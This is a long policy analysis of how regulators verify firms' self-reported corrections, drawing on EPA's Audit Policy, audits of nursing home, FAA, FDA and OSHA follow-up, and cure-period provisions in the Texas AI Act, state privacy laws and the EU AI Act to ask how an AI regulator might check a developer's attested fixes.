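Even with perfect screening, EPA would not have known whether firms had corrected their violations. Screeners look for crimes and dangers in what a firm wrote, but a firm can describe a minor violation accurately and then fail to correct it. EPA had no other evidence of correction, because it had no performance measures for the program and did not systematically track data to learn what the program achieved. The agency agreed to the Inspector General's four recommendations, which covered guidance, training, performance measures and portal improvements, and aimed to complete them by September 2023.

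EPA's leadership has since put more weight on self-reporting. Pritzlaff (2025), in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, told EPA's civil enforcement staff to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting, an approach called "find and fix." The memo also withdrew 2021 guidance that had encouraged staff to consider independent audits and third-party verification in settlements. Staff now need approval from the head of the enforcement office before negotiating for either. Pritzlaff argued that demands beyond what the law requires prolong negotiations and delay compliance. Such delays matter, especially when pollution continues during the talks. But a quick settlement protects people only if the firm does what it agreed to do, and the new rule makes it harder for EPA to get independent evidence of that.

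### State audit privilege and immunity laws

While EPA was developing its policy, many states were writing laws that gave firms more protection, in the form of audit privilege and immunity. An audit privilege is a legal right to withhold the findings of an internal compliance audit from regulators or courts, which can keep the state from learning about a violation. Immunity frees a firm from penalties for a violation, but only if the firm reports and corrects it.

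Oregon passed the first of these laws in 1993, creating a privilege but no immunity. Texas followed in 1995 and Michigan in 1996, each providing both privilege and immunity. More than twenty states eventually adopted some version.

Supporters argued that the existing law punished firms for auditing themselves, because a thorough audit produces a written list of violations that prosecutors or people suing the firm could use against it. They often cited the brewer Coors, which studied the air pollution from its Colorado brewery in the early 1990s, found that emissions were much higher than expected, and reported this to the state. Colorado responded with a penalty of about $1 million, which it later reduced. If other firms concluded from this that they should not measure their emissions, the public would be worse off, because violations would go undiscovered and uncorrected.

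EPA shared the goal but strongly opposed both protections. In 1995 it gave several reasons for rejecting a privilege:

- Secrecy would undermine public trust in firms' ability to police themselves.
- Firms could label almost any damaging evidence as audit material, including health studies and data on contaminated sediment.
- Courts would have to hold expensive private hearings to decide what the privilege covered.
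- There was no evidence that firms needed it, since auditing had grown rapidly without it.

On the last point, EPA relied on a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. The few large and mid-sized companies that did not audit generally saw no need to, and they ranked concern about confidentiality among the least important factors in their decisions. More than half of the respondents said they would expand auditing in exchange for lower penalties. If those answers were candid, they support reducing penalties much more than they support secrecy, though they are weaker evidence about small firms. EPA's alternative was also incomplete. The agency argued only that its policy removed the need for a privilege against the government, so a firm that worried about lawsuits from its neighbors would still have had a reason to want one.

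EPA opposed immunity, arguing that it would stop states from imposing penalties that matched the seriousness of a violation. EPA's own policy also lowers penalties, but the agency keeps the discretion to act in serious cases.

An audit privilege makes it harder to confirm that a firm has corrected a violation. Under Oregon's law, a firm loses the privilege if the audit shows a violation and the firm does not promptly begin to correct it and pursue the correction with reasonable diligence. But a regulator who cannot see the audit may not know there was a violation, and so would have no reason to ask a court to lift the privilege. EPA pointed out that an audit report may also contain the cause of the violation, the extent of the harm and what the firm would have to do to prevent a recurrence. An official would need those facts to judge whether a correction was adequate.

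The laws survived, but EPA had strong leverage to narrow them. States run many federal environmental programs on EPA's behalf and must have adequate enforcement powers to do so. EPA argued that broad privilege and immunity laws could leave a state without those powers. Texas and Michigan negotiated with the agency and narrowed their laws in the late 1990s. Texas, for example, gave up its privilege in criminal cases. Federal courts had also refused to recognize an environmental audit privilege in government investigations.

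### Whether firms that disclosed later complied better

Researchers have used EPA's records to study which violations firms disclose, why they come forward and what they do afterward.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. One explanation is that firms disclose their small violations and conceal the large ones. Another is that audits may be good at finding missing paperwork, while inspectors concentrate on serious pollution. The comparison cannot settle which explanation is right. Missing paperwork can matter too, since firefighters may depend on a chemical inventory when they enter a burning building.

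Enforcement pressure also prompts some voluntary disclosures. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced enforcement activity, such as an inspection, or if they had immunity from prosecution for the disclosed violations. The effect of immunity supports part of the case for state immunity laws, because it suggests that firms respond to the offer. It does not show that the disclosed violations were serious or that firms corrected them.

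Disclosure can bring a further benefit that EPA did not write into the policy. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) used data on hazardous waste enforcement and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. Facilities with poor compliance records benefited more than those with good ones. Stafford concluded that firms may be able to disclose small violations strategically to reduce the attention they receive. If they do, regulators are reducing scrutiny most at the facilities they have most reason to inspect.

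*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) tested whether regulators were justified in relaxing enforcement for firms that disclosed their own violations. It found that regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms, and that the firms went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was warranted. This is the best evidence for trusting firms that report themselves.

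Toffel and Short looked at environmental performance as well as recorded compliance, which was important because the number of recorded violations depends on how often inspectors visit. Suppose two factories each break a rule on half of all days. Inspectors visit the first four times and the second, which has disclosed a violation, only twice. On average, they will record two violations at the first and one at the second. The second factory would appear to comply better, although both break the rule equally often.

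An earlier version of the same research, circulated as a working paper in 2008, found the improvement only at facilities with clean compliance records. Officials could easily act on that difference, because a firm's record is usually available before they have to make a decision. The finding fits with another study by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Among facilities that had committed to police themselves, those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

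The 2010 study also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. These results are compatible because a firm can know that inspectors visit often without anyone having threatened it. A firm that makes a promise to escape a specific threat may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

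*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules among manufacturing facilities in Michigan. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to audit. The result does not directly contradict Toffel and Short's, because a firm can audit itself without disclosing anything to EPA, and the benefit they found may come from disclosure and the commitments attached to it. The Michigan study also covers only one state and one set of rules, and it may have missed a small effect. But it is a reason not to assume that having an internal audit program improves a firm's behavior.

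All of these studies are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to audit and disclose. A firm that does so may already have been planning to improve, perhaps because it had hired a better environmental manager. Researchers can compare disclosers with similar firms that did not disclose, but they cannot observe everything that led the disclosers to come forward. Disclosure could therefore be a useful sign that a firm is well run even if disclosing caused no improvement.

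### How much of this applies to AI

The studies are most useful for deciding what kind of developer to trust. They suggest giving more credit to a developer that has a clean record and came forward without being threatened, in a field where regulators regularly check. They are much less useful for deciding whether a developer has fixed a particular flaw, because most of them measured later compliance. For example, a factory might report a leaking storage tank and certify that it has repaired it. If an inspector checks the air filters two years later and finds nothing wrong, a study of compliance with air pollution rules would count the factory as a success even if the tank were still leaking.

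How easily an official can verify a correction also depends on the kind of violation. According to Kirkland, about 55.3% of the disclosed violations fell under EPCRA, compared with 17% under the Clean Air Act and 3.5% under the main hazardous waste law. If a company failed to file a chemical inventory required by EPCRA, an official can often confirm the correction by checking that the form has arrived, although the form may contain errors. A developer's description of how it retrained a chatbot doesn't give an official comparable evidence that the flaw has been fixed.

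Some AI violations resemble paperwork violations, such as failing to publish a required safety document or to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A regulator could reasonably close these cases on the developer's certification and spot-check a few, as EPA does in Category 1. But EPA did not extend automatic closure to air or water pollution, where confirming a correction is harder. An AI regulator that closed cases about a model's behavior on the developer's word alone would be trusting firms more than EPA does, with less ability to check them.

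The conditions for using the Audit Policy also make its record look better than an AI regulator should expect. Under the fourth condition, a firm generally cannot get relief for a violation that the government is already investigating or that a third party has complained about. X announced its restrictions on Grok after the images had drawn worldwide criticism, and Tesla filed its Autopilot recall after NHTSA had investigated, so neither company could have met a condition like this. The firms in the environmental studies had volunteered, at least formally, whereas many AI developers will attest to a fix because someone else has already exposed the flaw. Repeat violations or serious harm would disqualify other developers. The environmental evidence does not show that attestations from such firms are reliable, and the results for firms with poor records suggest that they may not be.

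The environmental firms also knew that inspectors could arrive with their own equipment. Few AI developers face anything comparable. If inspections are part of what makes firms disclose violations and keep their commitments, an AI regulator cannot expect the same results from copying the lower penalties without the inspections. Economists who model self-reporting usually assume that the regulator has some independent chance of catching a firm that does not report a violation.

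The dispute over audit privilege may matter more for AI than it did for pollution. A state that could not read a factory's audit could still sample the river, but a regulator checking how a chatbot behaves in private conversations may have only the developer's logs and internal tests. A law that let developers keep those tests secret could remove most of the evidence a regulator would use to check a fix. The worry raised by supporters of audit privilege also applies to AI, since a developer that expects its own tests to appear in a lawsuit may run fewer of them. EPA's compromise was to lower penalties for firms that disclose and to avoid routine requests for audit reports, while keeping the power to demand information when it had independent evidence of a violation. An AI regulator could do the same, but that power would be of little use without independent evidence, such as user complaints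 or the regulator's own tests.

Some features of EPA's program would transfer more easily. An AI regulator could start the disclosure clock when any employee has good reason to suspect a flaw, refuse leniency for repeated flaws, and make every closure depend on the accuracy of the developer's statement. But this last condition deters false statements only if someone might later discover them. If a chemical inventory is missing, an inspector can still discover that two years later. By then an AI developer may have replaced its model several times, and unless it kept the version it certified, nobody will be able to test whether its statement was true.

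## What inspectors find when they return to corrected violations

A firm's later compliance record rarely shows whether it corrected the violation it reported. US government auditors have gathered more direct evidence in four other fields, by examining what regulators did after they told nursing homes, airlines, food plants and ordinary workplaces to correct a violation, or accepted a promise to do so. Most of the auditors' figures show how often regulators checked for the correction, and only a few show what they found.

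A missing follow-up inspection is easy to confuse with a failed correction. A nursing home that no inspector revisited may have corrected all of its violations or none, whereas if an inspector returned to a food plant and found the same violation, the correction failed or never happened.

### Nursing homes: accepting the plan as proof

State agencies inspect nursing homes for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs. Inspectors rate each deficiency from A to L by how severe and how widespread it is. For any deficiency rated B through L, the home must submit a plan that states how it has corrected or will correct the problem, and by what date. Someone from the home signs the plan, but the form auditors examined did not include a statement that the home would carry the plan out.

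In its manual, CMS calls this plan the home's "allegation of compliance" and tells the state to verify compliance before certifying the home. An inspector must return in person for more serious deficiencies, but the state can check less serious ones by mail or telephone, using evidence such as repair invoices or sign-in sheets from staff training.

HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) combined nine state reviews by the inspector general of the US health department. In each state, auditors drew a random sample of 70 less serious and 30 more serious deficiencies from a single year between 2012 and 2016. They searched the state's files for evidence that someone had verified the correction. Missouri and Oregon had verified corrections properly. In the other seven states, the evidence was missing or insufficient for 326 of 700 deficiencies,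 or 47%. The share was 60% for the less serious deficiencies and 15% for the more serious ones.

In one of the less serious cases, a nursing assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home wrote that it had fired the assistant and trained its staff on the use of restraints, and that it would train them again. The state had no record of the firing and no sign-in sheets from the training.

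Six of the seven states routinely accepted the plan itself as confirmation that less serious deficiencies had been corrected. CMS told the auditors that this was allowed, although in 2013 it had told them that states had to gather enough information to support a finding of correction. Three states had software problems that lost records, so inspectors may have made some checks that the auditors could find no record of.

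The audits don't show how many deficiencies the homes left uncorrected, because the auditors examined the states' files and not the homes. The estimated share of corrections that a state had not properly verified ranged from 5% to 92%, which reflects differences in how state offices did this work.

CMS agreed to review its guidance. HHS OIG (2022) cited the unverified corrections as one reason for a further review of the state agencies. That review found that more than half of the agencies had repeatedly missed federal performance measures, according to the advocacy group Consumer Voice. But it covered 2015 to 2018, before CMS received the 2019 recommendations, so it cannot show whether verification has improved since.

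### Airlines: closing the case before the fix

An airline that reports its own violation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can avoid a civil penalty, much as a factory can under EPA's Audit Policy. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and report it before the FAA learns of it. The airline must then submit a "comprehensive fix" with a schedule, and later audit itself to confirm the fix worked.

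The FAA must do more than EPA to verify a fix. An inspector must monitor the fix and decide whether the airline has implemented it satisfactorily, and a senior manager must agree before the FAA closes the case. The FAA began requiring the manager's approval after a 2008 scandal, in which it had let Southwest Airlines repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure the airline had solved the problems.

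For *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), the Transportation Department's inspector general visited 10 airlines, interviewed 53 FAA inspectors and randomly selected 110 of the 1,335 disclosures those airlines had made between October 2007 and July 2012. The records for 77 of the 110 gave no details of any inspection or follow-up. In 42, the records lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working.

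As with the nursing homes, a missing record does not prove that nobody checked. Inspectors said they had recorded their work in other databases, but those entries lacked the information needed to trace them to a particular disclosure, partly because confidentiality rules kept out identifying details. Managers could not have relied on the entries to decide whether to close a case either, and typically relied on informal conversations with the inspector.

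The auditors also found fixes that airlines had not completed. One airline had missed mandatory inspections of an aircraft battery, meant to prevent a total loss of electrical power. It promised to upgrade its maintenance software to alert mechanics. The upgrade ran into problems, and the airline missed another inspection. Even after the airline disclosed a second, similar violation, FAA inspectors did not know that the first fix was incomplete. In another case, a pilot had flown for two weeks without required security training. The FAA closed that case in March 2009, although the airline had until March 2011 to finish the changes it had promised. These examples show that an unfinished fix can pass two levels of approval, but not how often that happens.

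Three of the ten airlines skipped their own audits, and five checked only that they had made the change, not whether it worked. At seven of the ten FAA offices, inspectors did not routinely review the audits' results.

One airline did much better. It had returned a plane to service without the inspection required after a lightning strike. It then improved its inspection process, and the FAA closed the case. But the airline's own review board kept the matter open until lightning struck another plane and the board could see whether the new process worked. A developer that changes how its chatbot responds to a rare kind of crisis faces a similar problem, because weeks without a bad answer mean little if no user has had that crisis.

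Later changes can undo a fix, as they can in AI products. An airline might rewrite its maintenance manual to correct a violation, then remove the correction months later when revising the same page for another reason. Only four of the ten airlines had a process for catching such changes.

Later reviews of related FAA programs found similar weaknesses. A 2015 DOT OIG audit concluded that the FAA's separate disclosure program for hazardous materials lacked sufficient controls to ensure that airlines' fixes were effective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed a broader program under which the FAA works with cooperative firms instead of penalizing them. It found that no FAA office was responsible for overseeing the program, HSToday reported.

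### Food plants: finding the same violation again

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers better evidence about the corrections themselves, because auditors could compare inspections of the same plant. When the FDA finds significant violations, it usually asks the plant to correct them voluntarily, through a warning letter or another advisory step. The FDA is then expected to return and verify the corrections.

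HHS OIG's *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017) used FDA data on all 1,535 inspections that found significant violations in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The FDA took advisory action after 73% of them and no regulatory action after 22%. After excluding 38 recent cases, the report found that the FDA never made a follow-up inspection in 17% of the rest and did not return within a year in another 31%.

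The auditors then looked at 766 plants that had received an advisory action and a follow-up inspection. About one in five again had significant violations, and in about three-quarters of those plants the violations were identical to the earlier ones. Roughly 15% of the plants, or about 115, therefore had the same significant violations after the FDA had asked them to correct them.

The auditors counted violations as identical if investigators saw the same problem again or wrote that the plant had not corrected it. The 15% therefore includes both violations that plants never corrected and violations that returned after being corrected. Laboratory evidence can sometimes help separate the two. At a chili and spice plant in New Mexico, inspectors found the same strain of *Salmonella* as in an earlier inspection, which suggests the bacteria had survived in the plant. At another plant, rainwater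 leaked through the roof above the food and inspectors found *Listeria*. The FDA sent a warning letter, but three more inspections over the next two years found that the plant had not corrected the violations.

The true share of failed corrections could be higher than 15%, because a plant that corrected half of its violations might get a milder rating the second time and not be counted, or lower, because the FDA may have been more likely to return to the plants that worried it most. Still, about four in five of the plants had no significant violations by the FDA's own classification when inspectors went back, so asking for voluntary correction was useful.

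In 2010, the HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA make sure food plants corrected significant violations, but the FDA had not acted on this by 2017. It agreed to do so and said it was developing a system to track each violation. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) still found gaps in the agency's inspections.

### Workplaces: asking for more proof as the hazard grows

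The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces, cites employers for hazards and sets a deadline for correcting each one. Until 1997, it asked employers to send a description of the correction and some proof, but no federal regulation required them to. GAO's *OSHA Policy Changes Needed to Confirm That Employers Abate Serious Hazards* (1991) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general tested 424 case files in 1986 and 1987 and found that 47% had little or no evidence of correction.

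GAO also reported that in fiscal year 1989, at least 24% of OSHA's 3,301 follow-up inspections found that employers had not corrected known hazards. OSHA chose workplaces for follow-up mainly because their violations were severe, though managers could also pick employers who had sent no proof of correction. OSHA believed that the share among all employers was much lower. It probably was lower, but OSHA had no random sample to estimate by how much.

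In construction, an employer could satisfy OSHA without correcting anything, because the agency treated the end of work at a site as a correction. In 1988 it cited a contractor for scaffolds without guardrails, accepted the contractor's assurances and closed the case. Almost a year later, an OSHA inspector happened to drive past another of the contractor's sites and saw possible violations. An inspection found the same serious violation, and OSHA closed that case when work at the site ended. An AI developer could similarly retire a faulty model and train its replacement in the same way.

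OSHA responded to GAO with a regulation, 29 CFR 1903.19, which it explained in *Abatement Verification* (1997). "Abatement" is OSHA's word for correcting a hazard. The rule requires more proof for hazards that are more serious or take longer to correct.

| Situation | What the employer must provide |
|---|---|
| The inspector sees the correction within 24 hours of identifying the violation | Nothing, because the inspector records it in the citation |
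| An "other-than-serious" violation, or a serious one that OSHA has not singled out | A signed letter giving the date and method of correction, and stating that affected workers have been told |
| A willful or repeat violation, or a serious one that OSHA has singled out | The letter, plus documents such as photographs, invoices or test results |
| A violation above the lowest category that the employer has more than 90 days to correct | If OSHA asks, also a plan with a schedule and any interim protection for workers, and sometimes progress reports |

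The letter is due within 10 days of the correction deadline and must include a statement that the information is accurate. OSHA expected a simple letter to be enough for 90% of violations. For a serious violation of low or medium gravity, it generally planned to ask for documents only if the employer had a bad record in the past 10 years, such as an earlier failure to correct a hazard.

Employers must also post what they send to OSHA, or a summary, near the place where the violation occurred. OSHA expected this to make employers' reports more reliable. Workers beside a saw, for example, can see whether it has a guard and complain if the posted report is false.

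The employer still supplies the documents, and the rule does not require OSHA to reinspect. That matters less for a saw than it would for a chatbot, because a photograph of the saw's guard shows most of what an inspector would want to see.

OSHA asked states that already required such documents how often employers gave false information. On average, they reported a rate of 5% or less. That is encouraging, but states can count only the false statements they discover, and an employer can write a truthful letter about a correction that does not work. So the 5% does not contradict the 24% from follow-up inspections, many of which may have involved employers who had never sent a letter.

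GAO considers its recommendations implemented. According to the updated web page for GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1991), a 1998 directive also requires employers to certify the correction when they close a site, unless OSHA has directly verified the closure.

### What an AI regulator should assume at the start

If an AI regulator closes 100 cases on developers' attestations and retests none of the models, its files will show 100 fixed flaws even if the developers fixed only 60. The regulator should therefore treat the outcome of an unchecked case as unknown, and should not cite a high closure rate as evidence that attestations are reliable. Critics would be equally wrong to cite the 47% from nursing homes as evidence that firms lie about corrections.

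The missing checks do predict how the regulator's own staff will behave. Inspectors skipped verification or failed to record it even where the rules required it, and EPA's regional offices did not screen disclosures when nobody had clearly given them the job. The nursing home forms had no place to record how a state had verified a correction. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by requiring officials to mark every closed case as checked and fixed, checked and not fixed, or not checked. Poor verification is not inevitable, since Missouri and Oregon did better under the same federal rules as the other seven states.

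The results from return visits are more relevant to developers. In the food and workplace inspections, roughly one in seven to one in four serious cases still had the same problem or an uncorrected hazard. Until it has its own figures, an AI regulator could reasonably assume most attested fixes to serious flaws are real but about one in five is not. This is a rough guess from old and selective data about physical hazards.

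The guess of one in five may be too high for AI, since a developer can send a working fix to every user at once, while a construction firm has to correct its practices site by site. But a plant manager can see a hole in the roof, whereas a developer may sincerely believe it has removed a flaw that is still there, so for flaws in how a model behaves, the guess is more likely to be too low than too high. The regulator can replace it after retesting a few dozen attested fixes picked at random.

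## What cure-period laws let a developer certify

An official can retest a fix that a developer has attested to only if the law allows it. Where the law sets a cure period, its wording determines whether the official may question the company's statement, what evidence they can demand, and what the penalty is for a false statement.

The main example of a cure-period law for AI is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide, and leaves nearly all enforcement to the state attorney general.

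### What Texas requires, and what it leaves out

An attorney general who decides that someone has violated the Act must send a written notice naming the provisions involved, and cannot sue before the 60th day after that notice. The attorney general cannot sue at all if, before the 60th day, the company does both of these things:

- It cures the violation identified in the notice.
- It provides a written statement that it has cured the violation, has supplied documents showing how, and has made any policy changes needed to reasonably prevent further violations.

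The cure and the statement are separate conditions, so if a developer states that it has cured a violation but has not, the attorney general can still sue once the 60 days have passed. The Act also sets no deadline for the attorney general to accept or reject the statement. For example, if the notice goes out on March 1 and the developer's statement arrives on April 28, the attorney general could spend May testing the chatbot and sue in June if the flaw was still there.

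The Act does not define a cure or set a test for one, so it is harder to decide what counts. A developer that had blocked the reported prompts could argue that it had cured the violation, while an attorney general who wanted a low failure rate in ordinary conversations could argue that it had not. The Act does not specify who must prove that the cure worked, and it gives the attorney general no right to retest the model using the developer's internal access. The supporting documents have to show "the manner in which the person cured the violation," and a description of a new filter would fit those words even if nobody had measured whether the filter works.

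Texas's privacy law is slightly stricter. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure*, it allows only 30 days to cure a violation, and the company must also tell the affected consumer that it has addressed the violation, if it has the consumer's contact details. The AI Act does not require this, although the person who reported a flaw is well placed to notice if it remains.

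An earlier draft of the AI law, available as AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), did include notice to consumers. It would also have required developers to act immediately if they had reason to believe that a high-risk system broke the law. For some dangers, they would have had to investigate the causes and tell the attorney general what they had done. Legislators removed these duties when they narrowed the bill. Under the final version, a developer can wait for a notice before reporting anything.

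The Act also does not limit how often a company can use the cure right. A repeat violation can disqualify a firm from EPA's Audit Policy, but a Texas developer could cure a violation in March, commit a similar one in September and get another 60 days. The attorney general might argue that the second violation breached the statement the developer made when curing the first, though the developer promised only to take reasonable steps.

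The 60-day wait also covers violations that no change to the product can undo. Oregon's privacy law, which had a cure period until January 2026, let the attorney general skip the notice if the violation could not be cured. The Texas attorney general must wait in every case and cannot seek an injunction under the Act in the meantime. A company that built a chatbot to encourage self-harm could leave it running for two months before the Act allowed a lawsuit.

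Most AI flaws would not violate the Act, because its prohibitions depend on intent. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of relevant conversations would probably be lawful, since the developer did not intend it to. Latham & Watkins' *Texas Signs Responsible AI Governance Act Into Law* (2025) reads the Act the same way, but warns that companies whose systems are merely capable of prohibited conduct could still face some risk, because legislators instructed courts to interpret the Act broadly. A developer that does not fix a flaw after receiving a notice may also find it harder to claim that the behavior was unintended.

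### Penalties and investigations

A company that does not cure a violation owes a civil penalty:

| What the court finds | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A violation that the company could have cured | $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation |
| A breach of the written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach |
| A violation with no possible cure | $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation |
| A continuing violation | $2,000 to $40,000 for each day |

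A developer that breaches its statement to the attorney general therefore risks the same penalty as one that never claimed to have cured a curable violation. The draft set higher fines of $50,000 to $100,000 for a breached statement, except in cases about prohibited uses, where failing to cure in time would have cost $80,000 to $200,000. The total also depends on how a court counts violations. The Act does not specify whether 1,000 harmful conversations are one violation or 1,000, so the minimum penalty could be $10,000 or $10 million.

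The attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The Act allows this only after a consumer complains through an online form, which the attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to post. The Texas Lawbook notes that the attorney general can still enforce the Act against violations found through investigations under other state laws.

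The Act lists eight kinds of information that the attorney general may request. Four are only "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, its inputs, its outputs, and its monitoring and safeguards. A developer could describe its safeguards in one sentence about filtering harmful content, which would add almost nothing to an attestation. The attorney general can learn more by requesting any performance metrics the company uses and any limitations it knows about. The broadest item is "any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary" for the investigation, which could include the developer's test results and a record of what it changed.

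Those documents would help an official find weaknesses in an attestation, but they would not verify it, because the developer produced them. A developer that never measured its failure rate would have no figure to provide. A demand is also meant to determine whether a violation has occurred, and the Act does not mention using one to check a cure. An attorney general could reasonably argue that an uncured violation is still occurring, but a developer might contest that.

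### The defense for flaws a developer finds itself

A company can also escape liability if it discovers the violation in certain ways, including through feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred or through its own testing, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST.

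Like the supporters of audit privilege, legislators had good reason not to discourage companies from looking for their own violations. But the defense requires only that the company discover the violation, not that it correct the violation, report it or stop using the system. Latham & Watkins describe the Act as limiting liability for companies that "identify and cure" their own violations. That would be a sensible rule, but the Act does not require the cure. EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, requires both disclosure and correction.

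The feedback provision may be even broader. If a user complains about a chatbot and the developer confirms the problem, the developer has arguably discovered the violation through feedback. Read literally, the defense could then protect almost any company that learned of its violation from a complaint. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat much of the Act, but officials should expect developers to argue for it.

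In June, Driscoll (2026) reported in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that the attorney general had not sued anyone under the Act or collected any penalties. This does not show how many developers have certified a cure, because the Act does not require the attorney general to publish notices or statements. A company could receive a notice, certify a cure and avoid a lawsuit without the public knowing.

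Meanwhile, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has used other laws. On October 23, 2026, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The AI Act's cure right does not apply to the two counts, because they fall under Texas's deceptive trade practices law and a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve OpenAI's new models. Such approval would be a far stronger check than anything in the AI Act.

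OpenAI responded that it works closely with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's images. Texas has since elected a new attorney general who promised more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*, so the state's approach may change.

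### What followed privacy cure notices

State privacy laws offer a longer record of cure periods. Several states ended theirs after a year or two.

| Law | Time to cure | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI Act | 60 days | No expiry date |
| Texas privacy law | 30 days | No expiry date |
| California privacy law | 30 days | No longer mandatory since January 2023 |
| Colorado privacy law | 60 days | Expired in January 2025 |
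| Connecticut privacy law | 60 days | Mandatory period expired in January 2025 |
| Oregon privacy law | 30 days | Expired in January 2026 |

Most companies that received notices responded quickly. Connecticut's attorney general sent more than two dozen notices in three rounds about defective privacy notices, the public pages that explain what a company does with personal data. Nearly all the companies took steps to comply, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). They added rights missing from their privacy notices, repaired request forms and removed false limits on what consumers could ask for. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75% of the businesses that had received notices complied within 30 days, while the rest still had time or were under investigation.

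Oregon had a similar experience. In the law's first year, consumers sent 214 complaints, and officials opened and closed 38 matters involving cure letters, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). Six months in, the department had concluded that most companies fixed their notices or request forms quickly, as quoted in White & Case's *Oregon releases report on the first six months*. A closed matter is not necessarily a successful cure, though, and the states' figures describe how companies responded rather than what officials found when they checked later.

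One Connecticut company, the online ticket marketplace TicketNetwork, did give false assurances. On November 9, 2023, the Connecticut attorney general notified it that its privacy notice was largely unreadable, omitted important rights and included request tools that did not work. The company had until January 8, 2024, to fix these problems. The attorney general said it repeatedly claimed to have fixed them when it had not. It did not finish until December 2024, and it paid $85,000 in a settlement. The attorney general described TicketNetwork as the only company in these rounds that had repeatedly made such claims.

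One company out of more than two dozen is an encouraging rate, but false claims about a privacy notice are unusually easy to catch because anyone can open the page and try the request form.

Connecticut's officials had reported good results from cure notices, but they seem to have recognized that other violations are harder to check. In the first year of the state's privacy protections for minors, they issued only two violation notices and relied more on requests for information. The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) explains that many of the issues were complex, not visible on the surface and "not easily 'fixed.'" The office chose to investigate when a problem lay in how a product worked. It was investigating a chatbot company over alleged harm to minors, and in a separate case it tested a fertility-tracking app on Apple and Android phones to see where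 the data went.

A company can respond promptly to a cure notice and still fix only the defect it names. After press reports that connected cars were collecting highly personal data, Connecticut sent a cure notice to a large car manufacturer. The company quickly updated its privacy notice to clarify which data it collected from consumers and which from employees. That may have corrected the defect named in the cure notice, but it did not necessarily change what the cars collected. Likewise, an AI regulator that complains about a missing warning should expect the developer to add one, even if the chatbot's dangerous answers were the reason for the complaint.

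### What other AI laws require of a developer

The European Union's AI Act requires much more of developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A developer that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the developer must investigate the causes and inform the authorities of the problem and the correction. Authorities can still fine a developer that corrects a violation, though they consider what it did to reduce the harm.

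To protect evidence, the EU law also requires a developer to tell the authorities after a serious incident before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Texas's AI Act imposes no such duty, so a developer there could replace the faulty model before anyone outside the company had tested it. The EU requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. Officials would need to confirm which date applies before relying on them.

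For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false information or refusing access to the model. It can also close a matter by accepting a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk, and can make that promise legally binding first. These powers come closer than any others in these laws to letting a regulator verify a fix.

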